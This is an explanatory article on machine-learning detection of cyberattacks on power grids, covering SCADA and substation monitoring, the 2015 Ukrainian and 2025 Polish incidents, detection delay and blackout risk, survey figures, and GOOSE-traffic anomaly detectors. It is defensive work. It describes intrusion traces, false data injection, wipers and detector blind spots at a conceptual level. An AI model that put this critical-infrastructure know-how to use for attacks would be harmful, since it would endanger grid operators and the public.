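# Machine-learning detection of cyberattacks on power grids: detection delay, false alarms and uncertainty-aware alerts

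## How a power grid is controlled, attacked and monitored

Machine-learning detection of cyberattacks on power grids uses trained statistical models to recognise when someone is interfering with the computers, networks or measurements a grid depends on. The models work on three kinds of data: the messages between a control centre and its remote equipment, the logs of the computers at both ends, and the electrical readings themselves. The computers, controllers and networks that run physical machinery are called operational technology (OT), unlike the office IT that handles email and billing. Utilities once kept their OT on closed networks and gave little thought to intruders. *Cybersecurity for Modern Smart Grid against Emerging Threats* (Mashima, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies now link these systems to their office networks and even to the internet.

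### One reading in, one command out

Operators monitor and control a power grid through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. For example, a sensor in a substation measures the current in a transmission line and passes the value to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer that collects the substation's readings and switches its equipment. A control server in a distant control centre polls the RTU, requesting its latest values over fibre, radio, telephone line or satellite. The server stores the reading, checks it against an acceptable range and displays it on an operator's screen.

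The control centre polls equipment in the field every few seconds. Hawk and Kaushiva, of the US Department of Energy, put the usual interval at two to five seconds in *Cybersecurity and the Smarter Grid* (2014). NIST, the US standards institute, gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. NERC, the North American reliability regulator, sets a maximum of six seconds in *Balancing Authority Control* for the data that operators use to balance generation against demand. Between polls, the control centre receives little except urgent alarms from the field.

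Commands follow the same path in the opposite direction. When an operator orders a circuit breaker (the large switch that connects or disconnects a line) to open, the control server sends a message to the RTU, which operates the breaker. A later poll returns two confirmations, the breaker's "open" status and a current of zero in the line. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes operators constantly checking such pairs, for instance by asking whether a line with no flow really has an open breaker. It also notes that people, not automatic systems, take most control actions, often after telephoning field crews and other control centres. A cyberattack alert therefore goes to someone who is already busy with other work.

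Protective relays work outside this loop. A relay measures current and voltage locally and opens a breaker when they pass a safe limit. It reacts within milliseconds, or a few cycles of the 60-hertz supply according to Hawk and Kaushiva. It needs no instruction from the control centre, and the operator finds out after the breaker has opened.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are faster instruments for monitoring the whole grid. A PMU records the size and phase angle of voltage and current, and stamps each record with a precise time, usually from GPS satellites, so that engineers can line up readings from substations hundreds of kilometres apart. ISGAN, an international network on smart grids, says that PMUs typically make 30 to 60 records a second and that SCADA is over a hundred times slower.

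State estimation runs every few minutes and turns many noisy meter readings into one consistent estimate of the grid's voltages and power flows. The grid has more meters than the calculation needs, and the laws of physics relate their readings, so a single wrong value tends to conflict with nearby readings and the estimator can discard it. Engineers designed this check to catch broken sensors. Operators then use the estimate to assess what would happen if a line or generator failed. Anderson and colleagues report that the rules require this assessment every 30 minutes and that control rooms in practice run it every five minutes.

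Control rooms already have a crude way to mark doubtful data. NERC requires operators' displays to show quality flags for missing or invalid inputs to the balancing calculation, because operators who question the data act later, and the risk of trouble rises during the delay. Operators cannot tell from the flag whether a failed meter or an intruder is responsible.

### What attackers do, and the traces they leave

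The attack on three Ukrainian distribution companies on 23 December 2015 included most of the kinds of attack that a detector must recognise. According to the US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, intruders opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The US energy department's Idaho National Laboratory later searched the public record for every trace that a defender might have noticed, and listed what it found in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

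The first stage was quiet intrusion and reconnaissance. Phishing emails probably gave the attackers their first access in May 2014, 575 days before the outage. They then scanned the network from inside to find out which machines were on it. Scanning is recognisable in traffic because one computer tries many ports (numbered entry points on other machines) in sequence and leaves an unusual number of half-finished connections. Later the attackers logged in with stolen but valid credentials. Such logins are harder to spot because only their context is odd, such as the hour, the machine they come from, or the use of an administrator's account in a place where that administrator never works.

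In the second stage, the attackers sent unauthorised commands that opened breakers in at least 57 substations over about an hour. A recording of network traffic would show instructions to field equipment that no operator had issued, and the electrical measurements would show breakers changing position and power flows stopping. At two of the companies the attackers worked through the operators' own workstations, and staff watched the cursor move by itself. A single command of this sort is hard to recognise as malicious from its form. Mashima and colleagues point out that the standard protocols between control centres and substations were not designed for security, so an intruder who has reached the right computer can send a message that looks just like an operator's.

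The attackers also corrupted the software of the converters that link substation equipment to the network, and wiped computers in the companies' offices and control systems. After such damage, devices suddenly stop responding and logs break off or disappear.

The fourth element was blocked communication. Control centres could no longer command the breakers because the converters no longer worked, and a flood of calls tied up one company's telephone centre for three hours. In traffic data, blocked communication appears as unanswered polls, delays or a sudden excess of messages. It can also be the main visible effect of an attack, as in December 2025, when at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms lost contact with their distribution operators, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

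False data injection means altering measurements so that operators or automatic controls act on false information about the grid. It was not part of the Ukrainian case, and none of the 21 techniques on the Idaho list involves it. Yet it dominates the research. *Machine Learning in Generation, Detection, and Mitigation of Cyberattacks in Smart Grid* (2020), a survey of the early detectors by Haque, Shahriar and colleagues, found that most of the effort had gone into its stealthy form, in which the false readings are consistent enough with one another to pass the state estimator's check. The remaining traces are disagreements between these readings and something the attacker did not alter, such as PMU measurements, a demand forecast or the grid's recent behaviour.

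Idaho National Laboratory counted 86 observable traces, 48 of them from steps before the outage, and judged that people had a good chance of noticing 34 of those 48. These counts are encouraging for people who build detectors, but the laboratory made them in hindsight. Many are traces that the attack techniques would normally produce, and nobody has shown that the companies' systems recorded them. CISA says the US team relied on interviews and could not review the technical evidence itself.

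### Three ways to detect an attack

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors traffic, logs or measurements and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. The oldest kind looks for signatures, which are fixed descriptions of known threats, such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious file. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA recommended a published signature for BlackEnergy, the malware found at all three companies. Signature matching is fast, and an analyst can see at once what triggered an alert, but someone must have described the threat beforehand. When one of the malicious files from the 2014 phishing campaign was scanned with 52 antivirus products, 16 detected it. Even a perfect signature for the malware would not have matched the breaker commands, which the attackers sent through ordinary remote-access tools and the companies' own control software.

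Supervised classifiers learn from examples instead of a hand-written description. Developers collect records and label each one "normal" or "attack" (or with the kind of attack), and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then recognise variants that nobody wrote a rule for, if they resemble the training examples. The main weakness of this approach is its dependence on training data. Haque and colleagues describe a comparison in which a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, beat a statistical anomaly detector at finding false data, but only when it had enough training data. Real attacks on grids are rare, and no utility will let researchers stage one on a live network, so most training data come from simulations and laboratory testbeds.

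An anomaly detector learns only from normal behaviour and flags departures from it. This approach suits OT better than office IT because much of OT traffic is repetitive. The same server polls the same RTUs for the same values at the same interval, so a new connection or an unfamiliar command stands out. In principle, such a detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags anything else that is new, including a replacement meter or a change in the maintenance schedule.

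Much has been published on these topics, but practical experience is limited. In *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), Sadric, Pütz and colleagues surveyed nearly 800 papers on just one family of methods, models that take the grid's wiring diagram as part of their input. The papers cover forecasting, control, fault diagnosis and cybersecurity. They list limited real-world deployment and a shortage of open datasets among the field's open problems.

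### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most trained detectors do not output a plain yes or no. They output a score *s*, a number that rises as the data look more like an attack, or less like normal operation. Somebody has to choose a threshold *t*, and the system raises an alarm whenever *s* is at least *t*. Four outcomes are then possible. An alarm during an attack is a hit, and silence during an attack is a miss. An alarm with no attack under way is a false alarm; silence with no attack is the correct result, and by far the most common one. Two rates summarise the errors:

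- miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

This false alarm rate is per decision. An operator is more likely to care about false alarms per shift, which also depend on how many decisions the detector makes in that time.

Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Describing a detector's performance therefore requires both rates. In Haque and colleagues' survey, two detectors tested on the same general network-traffic benchmark had almost equal false alarm rates, 0.67% and 0.7%, but the first missed 2.15% of attacks and the second missed 21.02%. Most entries in the survey give only accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, which is not enough to calculate either rate.

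### Ordinary events that look like attacks

Innocent events can produce the same data as attacks, a harder problem that moving the threshold does not solve. NIST notes that field sites often have remote access so that staff can diagnose and repair equipment. In a log, an engineer who connects at three in the morning to fix a fault looks much like an intruder. Each of the five kinds of attack resembles some innocent events in this way.

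| Kind of attack | Typical trace | Ordinary events with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet intrusion and reconnaissance | Scans, unusual logins, new connections | Emergency repair by remote access; the company's own inventory scan |
| Unauthorised commands | Breakers open without an operator's order | Relays trip after a lightning strike; crews test new equipment |
| False data injection | Readings disagree with other meters | A sensor drifts or fails; the grid model is out of date |
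| Destruction of devices or data | Equipment stops answering, logs break off | Hardware failure; a software update goes wrong |
| Blocked communication | Unanswered polls, long delays | Storm damage to a radio mast; a severed cable |

Storms are especially difficult because they cause several of these at once. Lines trip, links fail and sensors send false readings, while engineers log in from unusual places to make repairs. Some researchers have trained detectors to separate faults from attacks directly. Haque and colleagues describe one that classifies the state of a distribution substation as normal, fault or attack, with 90% accuracy on a laboratory testbed. A 10% error rate, even in a laboratory, is high for use in a control room, where faults are routine and attacks are very rare.

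### Waiting for more evidence

A detector that is unsure whether to raise an alarm can wait for more readings, which reduces errors but delays detection. Suppose an attacker shifts a reading by one standard deviation of the meter's noise, and the detector's threshold lies halfway between the true value and the false one. With one reading, the detector raises a false alarm on 31% of genuine values and misses 31% of false ones. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next, averaging *n* readings shrinks it by a factor of √*n*, and both error rates become Φ(−√*n*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both rates fall to 2.3% with 16 readings and to 0.13% with 36. At one SCADA reading every four seconds, 16 readings take about a minute and 36 take nearly two and a half minutes.

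The central problem in designing these detectors is that waiting for more evidence makes a detector more often right but delays its alerts. Faster instruments reduce this delay. A PMU delivers sixteen records in about half a second, although noise in records so close together may not be independent. More readings of the same kind also cannot resolve every uncertainty. If a failed sensor reports a constant error, averaging over a longer period confirms that the value is wrong but does not show whether a fault or an attacker caused it. To distinguish the two, the detector needs a different kind of evidence, perhaps from network traffic, and that evidence may be missing or contradictory.

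Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the detector's alarm. It includes the time spent gathering data and the inference latency, which is the time the model needs to compute its answer. The delay depends heavily on what counts as the start. In Ukraine, operators at one company watched the first breakers open, so the delay was almost zero measured from the breaker commands but 575 days measured from the attackers' first likely access to the network.

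## What a late detection costs

An attack continues after an alarm until somebody sees the alarm, works out what it means and responds. The damage from a late detection therefore depends on the time between the attacker's action and an effective response, and on how fast the damage grows during that time.

### Five stages of delay

The total delay is the sum of five stages:

1. The attack leaves a trace in data that a detector receives. A false meter reading arrives with the next poll, a few seconds later, but a login on an unmonitored computer may never reach the detector.
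2. The detector gathers enough evidence and raises an alarm.
3. Someone notices the alarm.
4. Someone diagnoses it, which means deciding whether a fault, a colleague or an intruder is responsible.
5. Someone acts, for example by closing a remote connection, blocking an account or sending a crew to run a substation by hand.

Detection delay covers only the time up to the alarm. A better model shortens this delay, but staff still take as long to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act, unless the alert includes information that makes diagnosis easier. Recovery, meaning repair and the return to normal service, usually comes after all five stages, though staff sometimes begin it before they know they are under attack.

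### Steady losses and sudden ones

Some losses grow more or less steadily with delay. Software that erases data ruins more files with every minute it runs. Similarly, in the Ukrainian attack of 2015, intruders opened breakers at roughly one substation a minute for about an hour. If they spread the work evenly, cutting them off after ten minutes would have kept power on for most of the customers who lost it. Faster detection of the breaker commands would have added little, because some operators were already watching but had no way to take back control.

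Other losses jump when a physical quantity crosses a limit. For example, automatic generation control (AGC) is a control-centre program that compares the grid's frequency and its power exchanges with neighbouring grids against targets every few seconds, and adjusts power stations' output accordingly. If false readings make the grid seem to have too much power, AGC lowers generation and creates a real shortage. The frequency then falls, and at a set limit relays disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

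Public accounts of real attacks rarely contain enough data to plot loss against delay, but a calculation with invented round numbers shows the shape of the curve. Suppose false readings on a 60-hertz grid lead AGC to withdraw *r* = 100 megawatts of generation every minute. Governors on the generators respond automatically to falling frequency, and so to some extent do customers' motors. Together they make up *β* = 2,000 megawatts for each hertz of the fall. They settle within seconds, so after *t* minutes the frequency has fallen by

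*Δf* = *r* × *t* ÷ *β* = 0.05 × *t* hertz.

If relays start to disconnect customers at 59.5 hertz, the grid reaches that limit after ten minutes.

If operators remove the false readings after *T* minutes, before the limit, and AGC restores generation as fast as it withdrew it, the shortage rises to *r* × *T* megawatts and takes another *T* minutes to disappear. The automatic responses then have to cover *r* × *T*² megawatt-minutes in all, which is 15 megawatt-hours for a three-minute delay, 60 for six minutes and 135 for nine. The loss grows faster than the delay, but it is still only the cost of some reserve energy, and customers barely notice. If the operators take ten minutes, the relays act and part of the grid blacks out.

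Nobody knows beforehand how long staff will take to respond, and this uncertainty turns the sudden jump into a gradually rising risk. Let *d* be the detection delay and *m* the average time from the alarm to an effective action, both in minutes. If response times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), the chance that the response comes too late is

*p* = exp(−(10 − *d*) ÷ *m*).

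| Detection delay | Risk of a blackout if staff need 5 minutes on average | Risk if staff need 15 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 14% | 51% |
| 2 minutes | 20% | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 37% | 72% |
| 8 minutes | 67% | 88% |

Real grids have other protections and different numbers, so only the general pattern applies to them. A minute saved before the alarm reduces the risk by the same amount as a minute saved after it. With a detection delay of five minutes, the slower staff face a 72% risk. A perfect detector would cut it to 51%, and responding as fast as the quicker staff would cut it to 37%. Waiting for more evidence raises the risk. For the quicker staff, it would rise from 17% to 22% if the detector waited for 36 readings instead of 16, as in the earlier example of averaging.

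### The large plant in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, intruders attacked wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, described most of the attacks in its January 2026 report and added one more plant in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The first report linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group called Static Tundra and left open whether another group, Sandworm, took part. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the main attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

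The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska dated the first suspicious activity there to between March and May 2025. An intruder entered through the plant's firewall and reached the domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's user accounts. Most of the systems whose files the intruder opened had "scada" in their names. The logs held traces of the intrusion from early on, but many resembled ordinary work because the intruder was active mostly in office hours and used the same kind of remote-desktop connection as the staff.

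Nearly a month after the intruder reached the domain controller, the plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords from a computer's memory. EDR software monitors what programs do on each computer. The intruder still copied the entire database of user accounts in the second half of July. Detection delay alone does not explain this failure. Staff may have failed to notice the alert, diagnose the attack or act on it, but CERT Polska does not report what they did.

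An effective response to that alert would have come more than five months before the destructive attack, but it might not have prevented it. CERT Polska found a second set of traces from late 2025 and could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both sets. If they were not, expelling the first intruders might have changed little, and the useful warning would have been perhaps weeks rather than months.

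On the morning of 29 December the intruder used the domain controller to distribute a wiper, a program written to destroy data. Antivirus software did not recognise the file. The EDR software blocked it when it began to alter files planted as tripwires, but by then the wiper was running on more than 100 machines. The detection was very quick measured from the start of the wiper, but late measured from spring. The software blocked the wiper automatically, so noticing, diagnosis and human action added nothing to the delay.

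Blocking the wiper did not remove the intruder, who tried a slightly modified version the same day. That attempt also failed. The modified files have compilation times of 13:17 and 14:10 UTC, which would put the second attempt hours after the first. Attackers can forge such times, but CERT Polska considers these consistent with the likely order of events. The intruder also overwrote parts of server disks by another method. The delay before anyone expels an intruder therefore still matters, even when an automatic block stops one harmful action.

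### Wind farms and a smaller heat plant

The farms had less warning than the large plant. The intruder had changed settings on some of their operator computers on 8 December, three weeks before the attack. On 25 December, four days before the attack, the intruder scanned the network and tried to log in at every farm that used one make of controller. Investigators know about these scans because the manufacturer later recovered part of the logs from the damaged devices. A detector can use such logs only if the device sends them elsewhere before the attacker wipes them.

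Accounts differ on how close these attacks came to causing a sudden physical loss. The Record reports that a senior minister said they had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The farms kept generating during the attacks, and CERT Polska cites analyses showing that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. This claim is more specific than the minister's, but it covers only the farms and not the heat supply from the large plant.

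The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The intruder reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the electricity distributor used to communicate with remote equipment. CERT Polska reconstructed the intruder's steps in enough detail to show how much warning each trace they left could have given.

| Time | Trace | Warning before the controllers stopped |
|---|---|---|
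| 18 December | Scans of the private mobile network | 11 days |
| 21 December | Scans inside the plant's own network | 8 days |
| 22 December | Attempted remote-desktop connections | 7 days |
| 25 December | Connections to three industrial controllers | 4 days |
| 29 December, about 5:30 a.m. | Intruder resumes activity in the plant network | 90 minutes |
| 29 December, about 7:00 a.m. | Steam turbine and water treatment stop | None |

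The plant could hardly have seen the scans of 18 December, because they took place on a network that the distributor managed. From 21 December, the scanning left traces in the plant's own traffic. That day was a Sunday, and in one part of the network the scan began with the address of the SCADA system. Such a scan should be easy to flag with an anomaly detector, but not easy to distinguish from an innocent one. The Record reports 11 days of reconnaissance, and CERT Polska reports a week. These figures are consistent if both periods start on 18 December, with the week ending on 25 December and the 11 days ending with the attack.

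Staff easily noticed that the turbine had stopped, and they began recovery at about 7:30, half an hour after the attack. Because maintenance was under way, they wrongly assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the similar events elsewhere, and its analysis then took more than three months.

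The intruder stayed active in the plant network until about 10:10, some two hours and forty minutes after recovery began, and could have tried to stop the controllers again. Staff restored the controllers to factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs. If they had diagnosed the problem correctly, they might have closed the intruder's route and copied the logs first.

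The attack caused only a brief interruption at the plant, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The controllers stopped 90 minutes after the intruder returned. That would have been enough time to disconnect the device the intruder used to get in, if someone had received an alert at 5:30 in the morning, believed it and had the authority to act. The eight days after the Sunday scan would have allowed a much slower response.

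### How long organisations take

Survey data are broader but less precise. Every year, the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training, surveys people who protect industrial control systems. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 of them, about a fifth of whom work in the energy sector. Of the 330 respondents, 22% had experienced an incident in the previous 12 months. SANS divides each incident into the time from compromise to detection, from detection to containment (when the attack can no longer spread), and from containment to remediation (when the intruder is gone and normal operation has resumed).

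| Time taken | Compromise to detection | Detection to containment | Containment to remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | 49% | 65% | 37% |
| 2 to 7 days | 14% | 13% | 22% |
| 8 to 30 days | 8% | 5% | 14% |
| More than a month | 17% | 10% | 20% |
| Unknown | 13% | 8% | 8% |

SANS has published two figures for the share of incidents contained within 48 hours. The report's key findings give 60%, as does SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025). *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report* (Christopher, 2025), a blog post about the same survey, gives 55%. The report is the better authority, but neither figure fits the table well. Organisations contained 65% of incidents within a day of detecting them, so the 48-hour share should be above 60% if measured from detection. They detected only 49% within a day of the compromise, so the share should probably be below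 55% if measured from the compromise.

Christopher also concludes that organisations on average detect and contain incidents within 48 hours. The table does not support this either, because the incidents detected quickly may not be the ones contained quickly. If detection and containment times were unrelated, organisations would have taken at most a day for each in only about 32% of cases (0.49 × 0.65).

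The newest survey is less favourable. SANS questioned 696 people in 2026, and 34% reported an incident. They detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours, according to Hinton (2026) in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, which describes this as the first slowdown in the survey's history. Hinton puts the share above half in each of the two previous years, but SANS published a figure of 49% for 2025 at the time. Leaving out the respondents who did not know would raise that figure to 56%, which may explain the difference.

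The slowdown could be chance. About 73 respondents had an incident to report in 2025, and about 237 in 2026. Even if these were random samples, sampling error could explain a drop from 49% to 41%. They were not random, and companies that sell monitoring products sponsored the 2026 survey. The claim of steady earlier progress is also doubtful, because Security Magazine reported 56% detection within 24 hours from what appears to be the 2022 SANS survey. It is safer to say that, for several years, roughly half of the incidents organisations know about were detected within a day.

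Hinton reports that dedicated OT detection tools found 38% of the surveyed incidents in 2026, tools at the edge of the office network found 31%, and human operators noticed 20%. By the time operators notice an incident, it has often begun to affect equipment, as at the smaller Polish plant, so an earlier automatic alert could help most in these cases.

### The case that detection is no longer the bottleneck

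SANS draws a different lesson from its 2025 figures. In the institute's press release, Christopher calls fast detection "a win" and says the difficulty is in what follows the alarm. According to the blog post, recovery is slow because a substation or plant controls a physical process. Staff can erase and reinstall an office computer, but before restarting a substation or plant, engineers must check the state of every device and confirm that each change is safe. In *Don't Just Detect, Restore*, Hoffman also complains that recovery is slower than detection.

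Recovery can also start late because people are unsure who has the authority to act, and a detector cannot settle that. A SANS Institute specialist who visited substations, ports and factories found that delays in real incidents and exercises often came from uncertainty about who leads containment and who may isolate a control system.

In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The government confirmed the incident and said it had never endangered the wider energy system (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The *Telegraph* blamed hackers linked to Iran, but the government has not attributed the attack to anyone. The plant was reportedly a "peaker", a generator that runs only when demand is high.

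Four days is far longer than any plausible delay in noticing that a generator has stopped, but the case shows little about how that time was spent. In *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026), a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ points out that no details had been released about how the attack happened, and that four days could be a quick recovery if the damage was severe. Without the date of the break-in, outsiders can't tell whether the intruders were in the network for an hour or half a year before the outage. An alert during that time might have prevented it.

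The survey figures also weaken the objection. Organisations took more than a month to remediate 20% of incidents, but they also took more than a month to detect 17%, and for another 13% they did not know how long detection had taken. Detection is usually fast, but a substantial minority of incidents go undetected for a long time. That minority includes the attacks utilities have most reason to fear, such as the one on the large Polish plant, in which an intruder prepares for months.

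Recovery time also depends partly on how early the response begins. Staff would have had more than 100 computers to rebuild if the EDR software had stopped the wiper a few hours later, and perhaps none if someone had removed the intruder in summer. Money spent on detection can therefore also shorten recovery, although backups and practised procedures were clearly decisive in the smaller plant's recovery once the turbine had stopped.

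The objection is strongest for diagnosis. An alert appeared months ahead at the large plant but did not lead to the intruder's removal, and people at the smaller plant saw the disturbance at once but misread it. An earlier alarm of the same quality might have made no difference at either plant. An alert that connected the stopped turbine with the scan of 21 December, or warned staff that they had no network evidence to rule out an intruder, might have saved more time than a faster one.

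### Whether AI gives attackers more speed

If attackers need less time, the same detection delay leaves defenders less time to respond. The Polish attacks offer limited and mixed evidence on whether AI saves attackers time. CERT Polska thinks a large language model probably wrote most of the wiper used at the manufacturing company, which differed from the one used at the large heat plant. It overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was significantly slower than overwriting whole files would have been. AI may therefore have shortened the programming but lengthened the attack, leaving more time to detect and stop it.

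Ordinary scripts, without AI, already make the destructive phase fast. At the smaller plant, the intruder reset three network switches and seven devices that connect serial equipment to the network. CERT Polska concluded from the timing of the requests that a program was sending them. Reconnaissance was slower and clumsier. CERT Polska believes that the intruder tried remote-desktop passwords by hand, and some connections failed on the day of the attack because the intruder did not know which port the equipment used.

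AI could therefore save attackers the most time in the days of exploration that give defenders their best warning. There is little evidence that it already does so in power grids. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, refers readers to a warning about AI-driven attacks on Siemens controllers, the same make that the intruder stopped at the smaller plant, but that warning does not measure how much time AI saves attackers. A third of the organisations in the 2026 survey are themselves deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, most often to detect threats and anomalies as they happen.

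In the 2025 survey, organisations detected 63% of incidents within a week of the compromise, 49% within a day and 27% within six hours. These figures can be used to estimate roughly how faster exploration by intruders would affect defenders. If intruders cut their preparation from a week to a day, the share of attacks noticed before the damage begins would fall from about 63% to 49%. If they cut it to six hours, the share would fall to 27%. This assumes that faster intruders are no easier to detect, which may be wrong, because scanning a whole network in an hour leaves a much denser trace than scanning it over a week.

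## Classifiers that watch network traffic

Intruders who explore a control network have to send messages across it, and these can stand out because OT traffic is repetitive. Machines generate most of it on a schedule, whereas people generate most office traffic, at irregular times. The layout of the network also rarely changes, and physics limits the values that a genuine message can contain, as Sen, van der Velde and colleagues note in *On Using Contextual Correlation to Detect Multi-Stage Cyber Attacks in Smart Grids*. A detector can therefore use a narrow description of normal traffic, but the description must allow for some variation, because traffic changes with the load on the grid and a short circuit can make many devices send messages at once.

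### From packets to a score

Much recent research deals with digital substations, where relays and other devices exchange GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event) messages over a local network. A relay can use one to open a breaker, and the message has to arrive within about four milliseconds. To save time, the basic protocol neither encrypts messages nor verifies who sent them. A device sends a message as soon as its status changes, then repeats it at growing intervals until it reaches a slow, constant rate. Every message carries a status number, which rises when the status changes, and a sequence number, which rises with each repetition.

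A detector usually receives a copy of the traffic from a network switch, so it does not delay the original messages. Software sorts the packets by sender and message identity, then calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the packets in a short time window.

| Feature | Attack that may change it | Ordinary event that may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | A scan from one computer to many | Staff install a new device |
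| Message type | Commands from a computer that normally only reads values | Engineers test equipment |
| Timing and number of messages | A flood, or suppressed messages | A fault sets off many relays |
| Payload (the content), including counters | A forged breaker status | A software update changes the format |

A model then turns the features into a score. Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks*, used autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reconstructs normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. Its average squared error over *k* features can therefore serve as the score:

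*s* = (1/*k*) × Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

Here *x*ⱼ is a feature and *x̂*ⱼ is its reconstruction. The largest terms in the sum show an analyst which features caused the alarm, such as a jump in the sequence number.

The team trained one autoencoder on the counters and related fields, and another on timing and traffic volume. The training traffic came from a working high-voltage substation of Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. They then tested both models, without retraining, on recordings of attacks in a laboratory substation with 18 devices. The counter model gave these results:

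| Window | Manipulated messages: windows detected | False alarms | Flood: windows detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 11 of 11 | 6 | 41 of 41 | 195 |
| 0.5 seconds | 7 of 11 | 6 | 48 of 48 | 1 |
| 1 second | 7 of 11 | 0 | 26 of 26 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 5 of 9 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The detection rates are rough because there are few attack windows, but their pattern limits the earlier argument for waiting to sustained attacks. Suppose an attack shifts *k* of the *n* messages in a window by an amount *δ*, and each message has independent noise *σ*. The window's average shifts by *kδ*/*n* and has noise *σ*/√*n*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is *kδ*/(*σ*√*n*). A flood affects every message, so *k* equals *n* and the ratio grows with √*n*. A brief manipulation affects a fixed number of messages, so the ratio falls once the window extends beyond them. A detector for both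 kinds of attack needs short and long windows in parallel.

The timing model was much less precise. With 0.1-second windows, it detected 9 of the 11 manipulated windows but raised 279 false alarms, because ordinary network delays also disturb timing.

### A detector for forged messages

Counters are little help in detecting forged messages if the intruder continues the count correctly. Presekal, Semertzis and colleagues (2026), in *Intrusion Detection System for Digital Substations Using Semi-Supervised Learning*, built a detector for such forgeries. Their test substation connected real protection devices to a real-time simulation of a power grid. They added recordings of scans, floods and other attacks, and two public collections of GOOSE traffic, one of which was the laboratory dataset that Lozano-Paredes and colleagues used.

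The detector describes traffic with three numbers:

1. A convolutional neural network, a type that finds local patterns in an array, examines the payload. Software first cuts or pads each packet to 256 bytes and arranges them in two dimensions. The network's output, *α*, runs from 0 for normal to 1 for anomalous. To imitate the shortage of real attack data, the team made only 1% of the training payloads anomalous.
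2. The Chebyshev distance, *β* = max |*x*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ|, compares each value *x*ᵢ in the payload with the average normal value *n*ᵢ and keeps only the largest difference. If a packet differs from the average by 3 in one place and by 40 in another, *β* is 40.
3. The third number, *γ*, measures how unusual the timing is. A Fourier transform converts the gaps between packets into the strengths of different rhythms. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these strengths and that of normal traffic. It gives a *p*-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both came from the same distribution, and *γ* is 1 − *p*.

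A self-organising map, another kind of neural network, reduces the three numbers to two dimensions while keeping similar cases close together. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups nearby cases. The detector treats a whole group as normal if most of its labelled cases are normal, and as anomalous otherwise. Because the detector outputs a category instead of a score, a utility cannot trade misses against false alarms just by moving one threshold.

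On average, the detector reached 96% accuracy, a false alarm rate of 3.9% and an F1 score of 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks detected). A false alarm rate of 3.9% is high for continuous monitoring, because at one decision a second it would produce about 140 false alarms an hour.

Timing was essential to this result because forged messages are copies of genuine ones with small changes, and *α* and *β* could not separate the two. Averaged across all the clustering methods tried, accuracy was 83% with the Fourier step and 66% when the same statistical test was applied directly to the gaps.

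Presekal and colleagues also report that the detector can identify previously unknown attacks. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because all the normal traffic in the test was GOOSE, so anything in another protocol was an attack. Real substations carry other normal traffic. The Red Eléctrica recordings, for example, included messages that synchronise devices and supervise backup connections. The team acknowledges that the convolutional network would need retraining wherever attackers use a protocol that normal operation also uses.

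Real faults make detection harder because a relay responding to a short circuit also sends a sudden burst of messages. The detector's accuracy fell to 89% when it had to distinguish between normal traffic, faults and forgeries.

In one experiment, Presekal and colleagues simulated a short circuit at 1.4 seconds, and a relay opened the breaker at 1.5 seconds and closed it again at 5.7 seconds. Forged messages arrived at 9.1 seconds and reopened the breaker. The three numbers changed at each step, but the team did not report how soon an alarm would have followed the forged messages. To reduce false alarms, they designed the timing test to need several packets, so the detector cannot recognise a single forged message. In their testbed, a single forged message did not open the breaker anyway, because genuine messages kept arriving.

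### Learning from labelled attacks

A supervised detector can judge each message separately. *GOOSEIDRS* (Alberto, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) trained one on the same kind of forgery. The model combines many small decision trees to estimate the probability that each message is an attack. Passing a lower threshold triggers a warning and passing a higher one triggers an attack alert, so staff can be warned early without treating the message as a confirmed attack.

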